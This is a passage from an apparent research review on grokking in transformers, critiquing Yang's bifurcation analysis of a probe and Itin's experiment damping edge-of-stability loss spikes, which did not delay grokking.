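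The more basic problem is that the pitchfork occurs in the probe. Yang's formula gives the stability of the probe's centers, not of any resting point of the transformer's training. Yang reports the plateau and jump in a different quantity, the spread of activity within each answer relative to the separation between answers. This ratio stayed high for thousands of steps, then fell by about four orders of magnitude within a few hundred steps as the network grokked. The ratio is a property of the transformer, but it changed at the same time as accuracy, so it doesn't reveal gradual progress before the jump. The experiment also doesn't show that the probe's instability caused the change, and it couldn't have done so directly because the transformer receives nothing from the probe.

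The critical precision does depend on the transformer, since it is calculated from the hidden activity. In one run that grokked at step 8,500, the largest variance was about 38 at step 1,000 and 160 at step 10,000. The activity reorganized between those steps, but these two values can't show whether the change began before the jump.

Itin tested whether instability at the edge of stability drives grokking. Earlier researchers had found that late generalization can coincide with spikes in the training loss, which might come from this instability. If the spikes caused grokking, damping them should delay it. Two methods of limiting large steps reduced the typical size of the largest spike after memorization about fourfold but did not significantly delay grokking. Larger spikes were not associated with earlier grokking, and without weight decay, large spikes occurred but grokking did not. With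 three seeds per method, the experiment could have missed a modest effect, but its results do not support the idea that these bifurcations determine when the jump happens.

Neither study tracked how the fixed points of a grokking transformer's training dynamics change with weight decay or the amount of data. Doing so would be the counterpart of Eisenmann and colleagues' work on recurrent networks.
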